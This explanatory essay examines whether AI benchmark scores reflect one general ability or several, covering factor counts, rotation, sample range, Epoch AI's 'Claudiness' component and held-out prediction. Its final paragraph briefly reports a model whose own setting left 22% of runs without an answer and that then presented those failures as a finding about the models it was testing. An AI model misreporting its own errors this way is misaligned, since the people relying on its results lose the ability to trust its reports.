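Instruction following and mathematics keep most of their reliability. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard lose more than half of theirs, so most of what they measured reliably was general ability. GPQA and MuSR had little reliability to lose. These estimates come from small samples of questions, and complete benchmarks would be more reliable, but the ranking suggests that instruction following and mathematics are much better established than the other four narrower factors. Zhu's data offer some support for a separate instruction-following factor. When Zhu grouped the twelve benchmarks by how strongly they correlated, ten formed one block, leaving out τ²-Bench and IFBench, another test of instruction following. In the three-factor solution, though, IFBench shared a factor with GPQA.

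### Random groups and leftover correlations

The narrower factors are supposed to represent the benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the benchmark labels, the CFI of the independent model fell from 0.344 to 0.113, because that model depends heavily on the real groups. The bifactor model's CFI fell only from 0.843 to 0.797. The one-factor model, which ignores the labels, has a CFI of 0.760, so the bifactor model keeps nearly half of its advantage over a single factor even when its six groups are meaningless.

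With random groups, the correlated bifactor model's fit fell only from 0.886 to 0.869, which was still better than the ordinary bifactor model's fit with the real groups. Good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model's groups are the right ones.

All six structures also assume that once we know a system's abilities, knowing whether it answered one question correctly doesn't help us predict whether it will answer another correctly. The modification indices, which test pairs of questions for leftover correlation, showed that this assumption failed for all six. The structures generally underestimated how related questions from different benchmarks were. The main exception was IFEval and MuSR, whose relationship they overestimated.

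Duplicated questions would produce leftover correlations, and so would a habit that affects many questions. Suppose some models often give the right answer in the wrong format. If two questions each have a loading of 0.4 on that habit, it adds 0.16 to their correlation, even if one is about chemistry and the other about a murder mystery. The test doesn't show whether such a correlation comes from the habit or from shared content. If the habit affected nearly every question, it would become part of the general factor, and some of what looks like general ability would be skill at formatting answers. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models.

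If benchmark labels are a poor guide to the residual structure, an analyst can drop them. Krumdick and colleagues did this with 65 models and 109,564 questions, every one of which they put to every model. In their model, the log-odds of a correct answer are

discrimination × (general ability + weighted sum of other abilities − difficulty)

and each question has its own weights, so two questions from one benchmark can draw on different abilities. This version predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a one-dimensional model did. It is not independent evidence for a strong general factor, though, because the fitting procedure explicitly rewards solutions in which general ability predicts well by itself.

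### Why the counts run from one to eight

The number of factors depends heavily on the rule for keeping them. On Zhu's 96 configurations, parallel analysis kept one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards better fit but penalizes extra parameters, selected four. Maimon and colleagues accepted any eigenvalue above 1, known as Kaiser's rule. That is a very low threshold with only 60 models and 44 tasks. If the scores were random numbers, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the eighth largest would be about 1.9, so under parallel analysis the threshold for the eighth factor would be nearly twice as high. The target of explaining 85% of the variance doesn't help, because part of that variance can be noise.

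Rotation can make a dominant general factor disappear without changing the fit, because the rotated factors imply exactly the same correlations. After extracting factors, analysts usually rotate them so that each has high loadings on a few tests and low loadings on the rest. In the six-attribute example, the first unrotated factor has a loading of 0.77 on all six tests and accounts for 86% of the common variance. The second has loadings of 0.32 on the coding tests and −0.32 on the writing tests. Rotating both by 45° gives a coding factor, with loadings of 0.77 on coding and 0.32 on writing, and a writing factor with the reverse. Each now accounts for 50% of the common variance.

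Maimon and colleagues required their eight skills to be uncorrelated. They recommend this kind of rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret, but it means their list cannot show whether a general factor exists. The rotation spreads what the tasks have in common over the eight skills, so even the writing tests in the example have a loading of 0.32 on the coding factor. Zhu let the factors correlate, and the high correlations among them reveal the general factor that an uncorrelated rotation would have hidden.

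The number of dimensions also depends on whether the analyst uses single questions or whole benchmarks. For example, six benchmarks might have 100 questions each, with every question loading 0.5 on general ability and 0.4 on an ability specific to its benchmark. Two questions would then correlate at 0.41 if they came from the same benchmark and 0.25 if they didn't.

| | 600 questions | 6 benchmark averages |
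|---|---|---|
| Correlation across benchmarks | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| First eigenvalue | 166.6 | 4.0 |
| First component's share of total variance | 28% | 67% |
| Next five eigenvalues | 16.6 each | 0.4 each |
| Components kept with 4,000 models | 6 | 1 |

Averaging cancels the noise in single questions, which more than doubles the first component's share. It also leaves only one score for each specific ability, so those abilities become unique variance and are not counted as dimensions. An analyst could therefore correctly report one dominant dimension from the averages, or six dimensions and a modest first component from the individual questions. This is partly why Hardy and colleagues could study six narrower factors with only six benchmarks, while Zhu, with twelve benchmark scores, could look only for abilities that several benchmarks share.

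Adding more benchmarks of the same kinds can also raise the number of factors found, as extra tests did in the coding and writing example. If that example had 22 tests of each kind, the same total as Maimon and colleagues used, the second eigenvalue would be 4.7, and parallel analysis would keep it even with 60 models. Maimon and colleagues included many similar tasks, such as six that ask whether two sentences mean the same thing or follow from each other, and at least eight about reading documents. This makes small differences between kinds of task more likely to appear as factors.

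Suites can also leave abilities out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual reasoning test based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, where the task is to find the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks are mostly text-based, so visual reasoning might be a dimension that a text-based suite cannot detect. But with ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so more models would have to be tested before this counted as evidence of a separate dimension.

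Finally, a wider range of models strengthens the general factor. Suppose we add much weaker and much stronger systems to the six-attribute example, so that the variance of general ability doubles while everything else stays the same. The correlation between a coding test and a writing test rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The first component's share of the variance rises from 65% to 77%, and the second eigenvalue falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Zhu's larger sample of 409 configurations, analysed on nine benchmarks, covers a wide range. Sorting the configurations by their factor scores produced two groups that differed mainly in overall ability, with average scores of 13.7 and 37.1 on the leaderboard's own index. Half of the weaker group came out by the end of September 2025, and half of the stronger group came out in March 2026 or later. A buyer choosing among the latest models faces a much narrower range,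 in which the smaller dimensions account for more of the differences.

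## Why do AI benchmark scores correlate more strongly than expert ratings of people?

The average correlation between pairs is 0.79 for Zhu's twelve benchmarks and 0.24 for the 28 footballer attributes. This difference changes what the first component means. At an average correlation of 0.79, the plain total of the twelve benchmarks captures 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69 of the 12 units of variance, or 81%. The first component captures 79.4%, so it is close to a plain average. The footballers' first component is further from a plain average because it weights attacking skills more heavily.

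(The first component can never capture less than the plain total. It appears to here because 0.79 is an average of rank correlations, while Zhu computed the component from ordinary ones. The average ordinary correlation can be at most (9.53 − 1) / 11 = 0.78.)

The difference probably doesn't arise because the benchmark scores are mostly measurements and the footballer scores are opinions. Halo should make opinions correlate more strongly, and measurements of footballers also correlate weakly. The first component of O'Donnell and Overstall's 123 match statistics explains 26.0% of the variance, so the average correlation among the statistics can be at most 0.25. If it were higher, an unweighted sum would capture more variance than the best weighted sum, which is impossible.

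People's scores on mental tests, which resemble benchmarks more than match statistics do, also have a weaker first component than AI benchmark scores do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores, compared with 90% for 19 AI models on five well-known benchmarks. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how AI models differ from one another rather than from the scoring method.

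### Why the range of models matters

Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of two parts. One is shared progress, which is the same on every benchmark, and the other is a skill specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 1 and no relation to the other skills. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

variance of progress / (variance of progress + 1)

The variance of progress depends on which models are in the sample. If progress is steady and release dates fall evenly over a period, its variance grows with the square of the length of the period. At about 1.7 units of progress a year, the results are:

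| | Releases over four years | Releases within one year |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared progress | 4 | 0.25 |
| Variance of each specific skill | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| First component's share, twelve benchmarks | 82% | 27% |

The specific skills are equally independent in both columns. But an analyst looking at models released over four years would see correlations like those on Zhu's leaderboard, while one looking at models from a single year would see correlations as low as those in the footballers' ratings.

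The research group Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own correlations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) to measure how long a task each can complete. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. The reading test Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from others.

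The range of models tested can affect correlations more than the subject of the tests does. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks and reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. That difference of 0.11 is much smaller than the difference of 0.60 between the two columns above.

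### Adjusting for model size and release date

If shared progress causes the correlations, they should be weaker among models of the same size or age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) controlled for size, using 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard and 4,395 open models. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted accuracy from the number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted accuracy across subtasks.

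The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. In the two-part model above, shared progress has 1.8 times the variance of a specific skill when the correlation is 0.64, and 0.9 times when it is 0.48. If size affects only the shared part, it therefore accounts for roughly half of the shared variance. The other half remains among models of equal size, which can still differ in age, training data and method.

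Kearns also reports a larger effect, but it is less convincing because a transformation of the scores explains it. The first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in an ordinary factor model and 41% in a model that included size. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. But the second model also used transformed scores, which stretch differences near the top and bottom of the scale. When Kearns transformed the scores without including size, the first factor again accounted for 41%. Zhu acknowledges misreading this comparison when setting a threshold for the date adjustment.

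A similar transformation had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The share of common variance seems too sensitive to such choices to measure the effect of size or date precisely. Kearns's average correlations are better evidence because they don't depend on how many factors the analyst extracts or how those factors divide the variance.

Zhu adjusted for release date instead of model size, which the developers of most leading models don't publish. Release date explains about half of the variance in models' scores on the general factor. Zhu predicted each benchmark from release date with a straight line and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The general factor's share of the variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, which suggests that the factor is partly a time trend.

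That drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop at all. The estimate also changes with the sample:

| Sample | Drop in the first factor's share |
|---|---|
| 96 configurations | 14.9 points |
| 89 base models | 24.1 points |
| 58 models with known training compute, date only | 16.5 points |
| The same 58 models, date and compute | 9.3 points |

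In the last row, adjusting for both compute and date lowers the share less than adjusting for date alone, although it should remove at least as much shared progress. The smaller drop is probably another sign that the share is an unstable measure. Zhu suggests that it occurs because the two predictors split the variance they have in common, but the adjustment removes everything that either predictor explains, regardless of how they split it.

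Newer and larger models really are better at most things, so neither adjustment removes an error from the scores. The adjustments show only how much benchmarks agree among models of the same age or size, which is often what buyers want to know, as Zhu points out.

### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to see whether the general factor had changed over time. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and GPQA Diamond (graduate science). Removing a straight-line time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In the two-part model, those shares correspond to average correlations of 0.88 and 0.71, so release date would account for about two-thirds of the shared variance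 in this sample.

Krakauer also analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | Benchmarks | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer concludes that the general factor was strongest when every developer was training larger versions of similar models, and weakened as developers began to specialise. Krakauer argues that a time trend can't explain the fall from 92% to 77%, because the models within each period are so close in age.

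But the first period is about twice as long as the second, which alone could explain the fall, without any specialisation. A first-component share of 92% corresponds to an average correlation of 0.90, which means that shared progress has nine times the variance of a specific skill. If all the shared variance came from steady progress, halving the period would divide it by four, leaving 2.25 times the variance of a specific skill. The correlation would fall to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%, slightly below the 77% that Krakauer found. Models released together also differ in size and budget, so this calculation probably overstates the effect. Seven models are also too few to measure a change of this size. For one pair of benchmarks, correlations of 0.90 and 0.71 on seven models each are within sampling error of each other.

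The 64% in the last period is even weaker evidence. If four unrelated benchmarks were scored on only four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, because very small samples produce large correlations by chance. Krakauer calls the apparent second factor in this period suggestive and says the data can't confirm it. Parallel analysis kept only one component in each of the seven samples large enough to test.

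Krakauer also removed the general factor (the first component) and found that seven of the ten correlations among the core benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. However, removing the component makes most of these correlations negative automatically. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on it, so each model's five residuals must add up to about zero. If the residuals also have equal variances, their average correlation must be about −1/4.

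The individual pairs are more informative than the average. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a leftover correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53, which suggests that the benchmarks form two groups, one testing hard reasoning and the other routine procedures. But models that do well on one group don't do badly on the other. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the most negative leftover correlation, at −0.80, but they correlated at 0.47 when Krakauer removed only the time trend.

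### Who is in the sample?

Professional footballers have already passed through a severe selection, which can weaken or even reverse a correlation. Suppose attacking and defending skill each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5 among everyone who plays. Their sum then has a variance of 3 and their difference a variance of 1. If clubs sign only the top quarter of players by the sum, its variance falls to about 0.73, but the variance of the difference stays at 1. The correlation among the signed players is

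(0.73 − 1) / (0.73 + 1) = −0.16

A player who is weak in defence has to be strong in attack to get a contract, and the other way round. Clubs also sign players for particular positions, which favours specialists.

The ratings fit this account but don't confirm it. In Sharma and Basnet's sample, the Overall Rating has a standard deviation of 6.6, compared with 10.8 for ball control and 14.8 for marking. Selection on overall quality could explain the narrower spread, but so could averaging, since the mean of 28 attributes that correlate at 0.24 would have about half the standard deviation of a single attribute. A better test would compare professionals with amateurs rated by the same reviewers.

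Kearns notes that developers may also be selective, releasing only the models that do well in internal tests. This should narrow the range of ability among released models, but years of rapid progress have widened it. Most developers want one product that can do everything, whereas a football club needs both strikers and centre-backs.

AI models also inherit abilities from one another, unlike footballers. The 4,576 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of them modified copies, use only 64 architectures. If a leaderboard contained a hundred slightly modified copies of a strong base model and a hundred of a weak one, every benchmark would separate the same two groups, so all the correlations would be close to 1. If one base model were instead better at coding and the other at writing, coding and writing scores would correlate at nearly −1.

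Shared base models don't always strengthen a general factor. Zhu's first factor was stronger when the data had one row for each base model than when it had one for each reasoning setting, perhaps because extra reasoning helps on some benchmarks more than on others. Models with separate origins can also resemble one another because, as Krakauer points out, developers train them on overlapping internet text.

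The ADeLe Team, which scores models on 18 abilities defined in advance, argues that factor analysis suits AI poorly because the population of models changes so quickly. An ability that every model has, or that none has, explains no differences among them and so can't appear as a factor. If all current models write grammatical English, factor analysis won't produce a grammar factor, however much grammar matters to users. The general factor therefore describes how a particular set of models differ, not everything they can do.

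Adding people to the sample makes this easier to see. Most people find the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy and do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't put the two kinds of test in the right order for both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to a large table of AI scores. A model with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a model with one. Because only nine of the test-takers were human groups, some of the improvement probably came from differences among the AI models. But only 6% of the table had scores, and the four-ability model settled on one set of abilities only after the analysts added assumptions about which people and models should do better than others.

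### Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for structure beyond the first component in a wider collection of benchmarks. The analysis included benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with scores on at least eight of them. It used each model's best score across its reasoning settings and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

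The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its main weights were positive and similar in size. They ran from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. This component is again close to a plain average. In a parallel analysis, the second was borderline and the rest looked like noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

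| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work with software tools | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

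A high score on this component means a model is better at multi-step computer tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from its general level. The five highest-scoring models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness". It thinks the pattern is probably deliberate, because Anthropic has concentrated on coding and other multi-step work.

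Release date is an unlikely explanation, since both groups include models from 2024 and 2025. How Epoch AI filled in missing scores is a more serious concern. If the models most similar to one version of Claude are other versions of Claude, its missing scores will come largely from them, which would make the family look more distinctive than it is. Repeating the analysis on models with complete scores would avoid the problem, though there may be few such models. The ADeLe Team adds that the benchmarks lean heavily towards reasoning and mathematics, so other differences may have had little chance to appear.

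### One deep ability or many separate efforts?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. Developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

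Benchmark scores can correlate equally strongly whether or not learning one skill helps a model with another. Suppose three developers have budgets of 2, 4 and 6 units, and each spends half on coding and half on mathematics. If every unit buys one point, their models score 1, 2 and 3 respectively on both subjects. The coding and mathematics scores correlate perfectly because both depend on the budget, which is the general factor here, even though nothing a model learned about one subject helped with the other.

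AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep world better, because training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them good at many tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. If one ability determined performance on every task, Anthropic's work on coding should have made Claude equally strong at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general training were enough. But this spending is not conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks could also improve performance on others.

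Adjusting for model size and date also can't show whether the correlations come from a shared underlying ability or from differences in how much developers spent on improving everything at once. Under either explanation, newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so comparing models of the same age or size weakens the correlations. The correlations that remain could still have either cause.

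Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a benchmark of some unusual skill, one that developers have not trained for, correlate with the general factor. They should in the deep world, but much less in the contingent world, because nobody has worked on that skill. But outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, so they can't easily tell which skills are unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the known examples unrepresentative.

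A training experiment would not rely on differences between developers. Researchers could take two copies of one model, train one further on coding alone, and compare both on unrelated benchmarks. If a single ability governs performance, the other scores should rise by about as much as the general factor predicts from the gain in coding, whereas only the coding scores should rise if the abilities are separate. The result may well fall in between, and it may differ from one skill to another.

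If the deep explanation is correct, a high summary score is good evidence that a system can handle an unusual task that no benchmark covers. Under the contingent explanation, the score is good evidence of this only if developers have worked on something similar.

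## Does what is left after the general factor predict anything?

If benchmark scores contained only a general factor and noise, a buyer could average a model's scores and ignore its relative strengths and weaknesses. Those differences are worth tracking if they help predict the model's score on a benchmark left out of the average or its performance outside the benchmark suite. There is decent evidence that several factors predict scores on left-out benchmarks slightly better than an average does. The evidence from real work is much more limited because it covers only a few models and tasks.

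### Predicting a hidden benchmark

Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. Each time, Zhu estimated three factors and a prediction equation from about 77 of the 96 configurations, then used them to predict scores for the remaining 19 or so.

Zhu compared five sets of predictors. The errors below are in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark, averaged over the four.

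| Predictors | Typical error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.741 | 46% |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 11% |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 0.438 | 80% |

Predictions from the three factors have about a sixth less squared error than predictions from the plain average. This gain is small in practice. If scores are normally distributed and a buyer uses the predictions to choose between two models drawn at random, the buyer picks the worse one about 14% of the time with the three factors and 16% with the average.

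The gain is larger as a share of the differences between models of similar age and size. Release date and size explain 46% of the variance, leaving 54%. The average explains roughly (77 − 46) / 54 = 57% of that remainder, and the three factors explain roughly (81 − 46) / 54 = 65%.

The first factor's poor result looks odd, since it carries most of the common variance. The probable reason is the way Zhu calculated factor scores for prediction. The three factors correlate with one another, and the calculation largely removes from each score whatever the other factors can predict. In the six-attribute example, coding ability and writing ability correlate at 0.71, so a coding score of this kind would be proportional to

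coding ability − 0.71 × writing ability

A system with 1 on both coding and writing would score 0.29, while a system with 1 on coding and 0 on writing would score 1. Because the better all-round system would score lower, this score is a poor measure of general ability. If it had been the baseline instead of the plain average, the three factors would have appeared to add 70 percentage points of explained variance, not 4.

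### Gains on each benchmark

| Hidden benchmark | Reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

The interval for τ²-Bench includes zero. Zhu links this to signs that τ²-Bench differs from the other economic benchmarks, but the estimated gain for τ²-Bench is about average, so the data may be too imprecise to show an effect. The intervals also leave out some uncertainty, because Zhu resampled the prediction errors without refitting the equations. Near-duplicate models don't explain the overall gain, which was 0.038 (interval 0.020 to 0.056) with one configuration for each of 89 base models.

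Three factors also reduced the squared error on the eight benchmarks (academic and coding) outside the economic group, by an average of 0.048. The error fell on seven of the eight, though Zhu calculated no intervals for these results. The extra information helps predict most of the suite, so it doesn't seem to be a special ability for economic work.

Predictions that are good on average can still be far off for individual models. For GDPval, the three factors explained 88% of the variance, but the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations above its predicted score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick fell furthest below theirs. Someone who needs the kind of work in GDPval should look at a model's actual GDPval score.

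### What could produce the gain?

Better prediction does not always require a second ability. Ree and Carretta's warning about incremental validity applies here, because three factors might just measure one general ability more accurately than a plain average does. There is a limit to how much this could help. With an average correlation of about 0.78, the mean of eleven benchmarks would measure a single ability with a reliability of

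11 × 0.78 / (1 + 10 × 0.78) = 0.975

A perfect measure of that ability would then explain 0.771 / 0.975 = 79.1% of the variance in the hidden benchmark, a gain of only 0.020. Zhu's estimated gain with three factors is 0.037, although the lower end of its interval is 0.019, just below 0.020. The gain was 0.021 with two factors, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. More accurate measurement of one ability probably explains part of the improvement, but it seems unlikely to explain all of the gain with four or five factors.

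Some of the rest may come from closely related tests. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Terminal-Bench Hard was still among the predictors. The plain average gives Terminal-Bench Hard one-eleventh of the weight, while a factor model can give it much more. τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking also belong to the same family. GDPval has no closely related test in the suite, and it had the smallest gain of the four. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but did not run it.

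Uneven difficulty could also contribute. Most models score close to zero on CritPt, the physics benchmark, so it mainly separates the strongest models from the rest. If scores on a hidden benchmark also rise steeply among the strongest models, including CritPt lets a linear equation's predictions curve upwards at the top, even if only one ability is involved. Adding the square of the plain average to the baseline would show how much of the gain such a curve explains.

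### The reversal with decision trees

Zhu fixed the hypotheses, but not the prediction method, before the analysis, and the direction of the result depends on the method. The main comparison used ridge regression. Elastic net, a similar linear method that can also drop predictors, gave almost the same gain, 0.036. Both methods favoured the three factors on all four economic benchmarks.

Two methods built from decision trees predicted better from the plain average than from three factors on all four. Replacing the average with three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 for a random forest and by 0.18 for gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors. These increases are about five or six times as large as the linear gain.

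Much of the loss probably occurs because the factor scores spread a model's overall level over three variables, whereas the plain average puts it in one. A decision tree splits the data on one variable at a time, so with the factor scores it can only approximate the boundary between high and low overall levels through a series of splits, and 77 models provide little data for that.

The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the factors contain no extra information. A fairer test would give the trees both the plain average and the factors. Zhu's preference for ridge is reasonable, since ridge also predicted better than either tree method when all three had only the average. Still, an analyst who put three factor scores into a random forest would predict much less accurately than one who used an average.

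### Why parallel analysis still kept one factor

Parallel analysis kept one factor for the same data, but it also discards the second dimension in the six-attribute example, where that dimension improves prediction. A similar structure could explain both of Zhu's results. Suppose twelve benchmarks form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.85 within a group and 0.72 between groups. The first two eigenvalues are

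1 + 5 × 0.85 + 6 × 0.72 = 9.57

1 + 5 × 0.85 − 6 × 0.72 = 0.93

These values are close to the 9.53 and 0.91 in Zhu's data. Parallel analysis would discard the second dimension here too. But in a large sample, weighting the two groups of benchmarks separately would explain 82% of the variance in the twelfth benchmark, compared with 76% for the plain average of the other eleven.

Zhu's benchmarks need not form two such groups, but a dimension of this size would produce a gain similar to the one Zhu found. The predictive test can also detect small differences with only 96 configurations, because it compares two predictions for the same model. A model that is hard to predict is usually hard to predict either way, so much of the error cancels in the comparison.

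### Predicting whole tasks from a few questions

Krumdick and colleagues tested a different use of several dimensions, predicting how a new model would do on tasks it had not attempted. They split their 65 models into 55 for training and 10 for testing, and repeated the split 20 times. They used the training models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and the abilities it draws on. Each test model then answered a few questions from one set of tasks, and the researchers predicted its accuracy on 112 other tasks.

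The version with several abilities predicted better than both the one-dimensional version and simple baselines. Its average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions, chosen one at a time to suit each model, and below 6 after 128. No method could have brought the error to zero, because the researchers measured accuracy on only 128 questions per task. With a sample that size, even a perfect prediction of a true accuracy of 70% would miss the measured accuracy by about 3 points on average.

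These error rates are weak evidence of how much the extra abilities contribute, since they also depend on general ability and on the choice of questions. Sixteen answers are also too few to measure many abilities separately. In the statistical model that Krumdick and colleagues used, an answer provides the most information when the chance of success is 50%. A question with a discrimination of 1 then provides 0.25 units, so 16 questions provide 4 units. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the information, so it would be 0.5 for a single ability. If the questions divided their information equally among four abilities, each would have a standard error of 1, which is as large as the typical difference the fitting procedure assumes between AI models.

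More discriminating questions would do better than this, and data from the 55 training models also show how the abilities relate to one another. Even so, the earliest predictions must rest mainly on general ability, which makes the study less useful for judging the size of the residual dimensions. It is more useful for making testing more efficient, since favouring questions with short answers reduced the text needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

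### Model size and instruction tuning

A residual dimension is less likely to be noise if it is related to something known about the models apart from their test answers. Hardy and colleagues looked for such relationships on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Using the bifactor model, which has a general factor and six narrower ones, they estimated how each factor varied with an AI model's size and with the training it received after its initial training. They controlled for architecture and for who submitted the model, since the submitter is associated with about 9% of the variation in scores, more than architecture is.

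Size was closely tied to the general factor. To measure how consistent that relationship was, Hardy and colleagues used

reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope across settings)

where the slope is the average gain from a larger model, and the settings are different benchmarks, architectures, submitters and kinds of further training. For ordinary benchmark scores the reliability was 0.53, so the slope's standard deviation across settings was nearly as large as the slope itself (0.94 times). In some settings, a larger model would bring almost no improvement. The corresponding figure for the general factor was 0.97, which on the same formula would put the standard deviation at only 0.18 times the slope. Much of the inconsistency in the benefits of size therefore belongs to particular benchmarks and practices and not to general ability.

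Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses, raised the instruction-following factor by 1.82 and was associated with a 1.03 lower score on the factor for soft reasoning (the MuSR benchmark). These two effects would change an equal-weight average of the six narrower factors by only (1.82 − 1.03) / 6 = 0.13, so the average would hide most of the change in the profile.

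The rise is the more convincing of the two. The instruction-following factor was among the most reliable of the six, and IFEval, the benchmark behind it, tests much the same thing that instruction tuning trains. The relationship is therefore unsurprising, but it is good evidence that the factor measures something real.

The fall in soft reasoning is less certain. The MuSR factor had a reliability of only 0.29 in the samples of questions. It also represents performance relative to general ability, so it can fall when a model's answers on MuSR are no worse. Suppose a MuSR question has a loading of 0.5 on the general factor and 0.3 on its own factor. If instruction tuning raises a model's estimated general ability by 0.6, perhaps because the model now formats its answers correctly on other benchmarks, and its MuSR score stays the same, the soft-reasoning factor must fall by

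0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.0

That is almost the whole reported difference. Comparing MuSR accuracy for the same base models before and after instruction tuning would show whether their reasoning really gets worse.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the more than 4,000 models by the general factor alone. That ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. If both rankings came from normally distributed scores with this correlation, a little under half of those models should have stayed.

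The top 40 could have changed completely because the leaderboard contains so many modified copies. It may include large families of models with nearly identical scores. If a family ranks there because of high scores in instruction following or mathematics, removing the narrower factors would drop all its members from the top 40 together. The forty changes of rank might then amount to only a few independent changes.

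The comparison shows that the choice of summary score strongly affects how the top models rank, but the new order is not necessarily better. A buyer who wants a model that follows detailed instructions, for example, should prefer a ranking that gives credit for doing so. Deciding which ranking is more useful would require an outcome measured outside the leaderboard.

### A tie on an index and a gap at work

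Epoch AI collected one such outcome by giving models some of its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But on the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

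The method comes from a first round in October, with earlier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

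The percentages in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) are the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfied. The items a model misses may be the hardest ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it can take over 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues say that if a human employee's work got scores like these, it would be rejected or sent back for revision.

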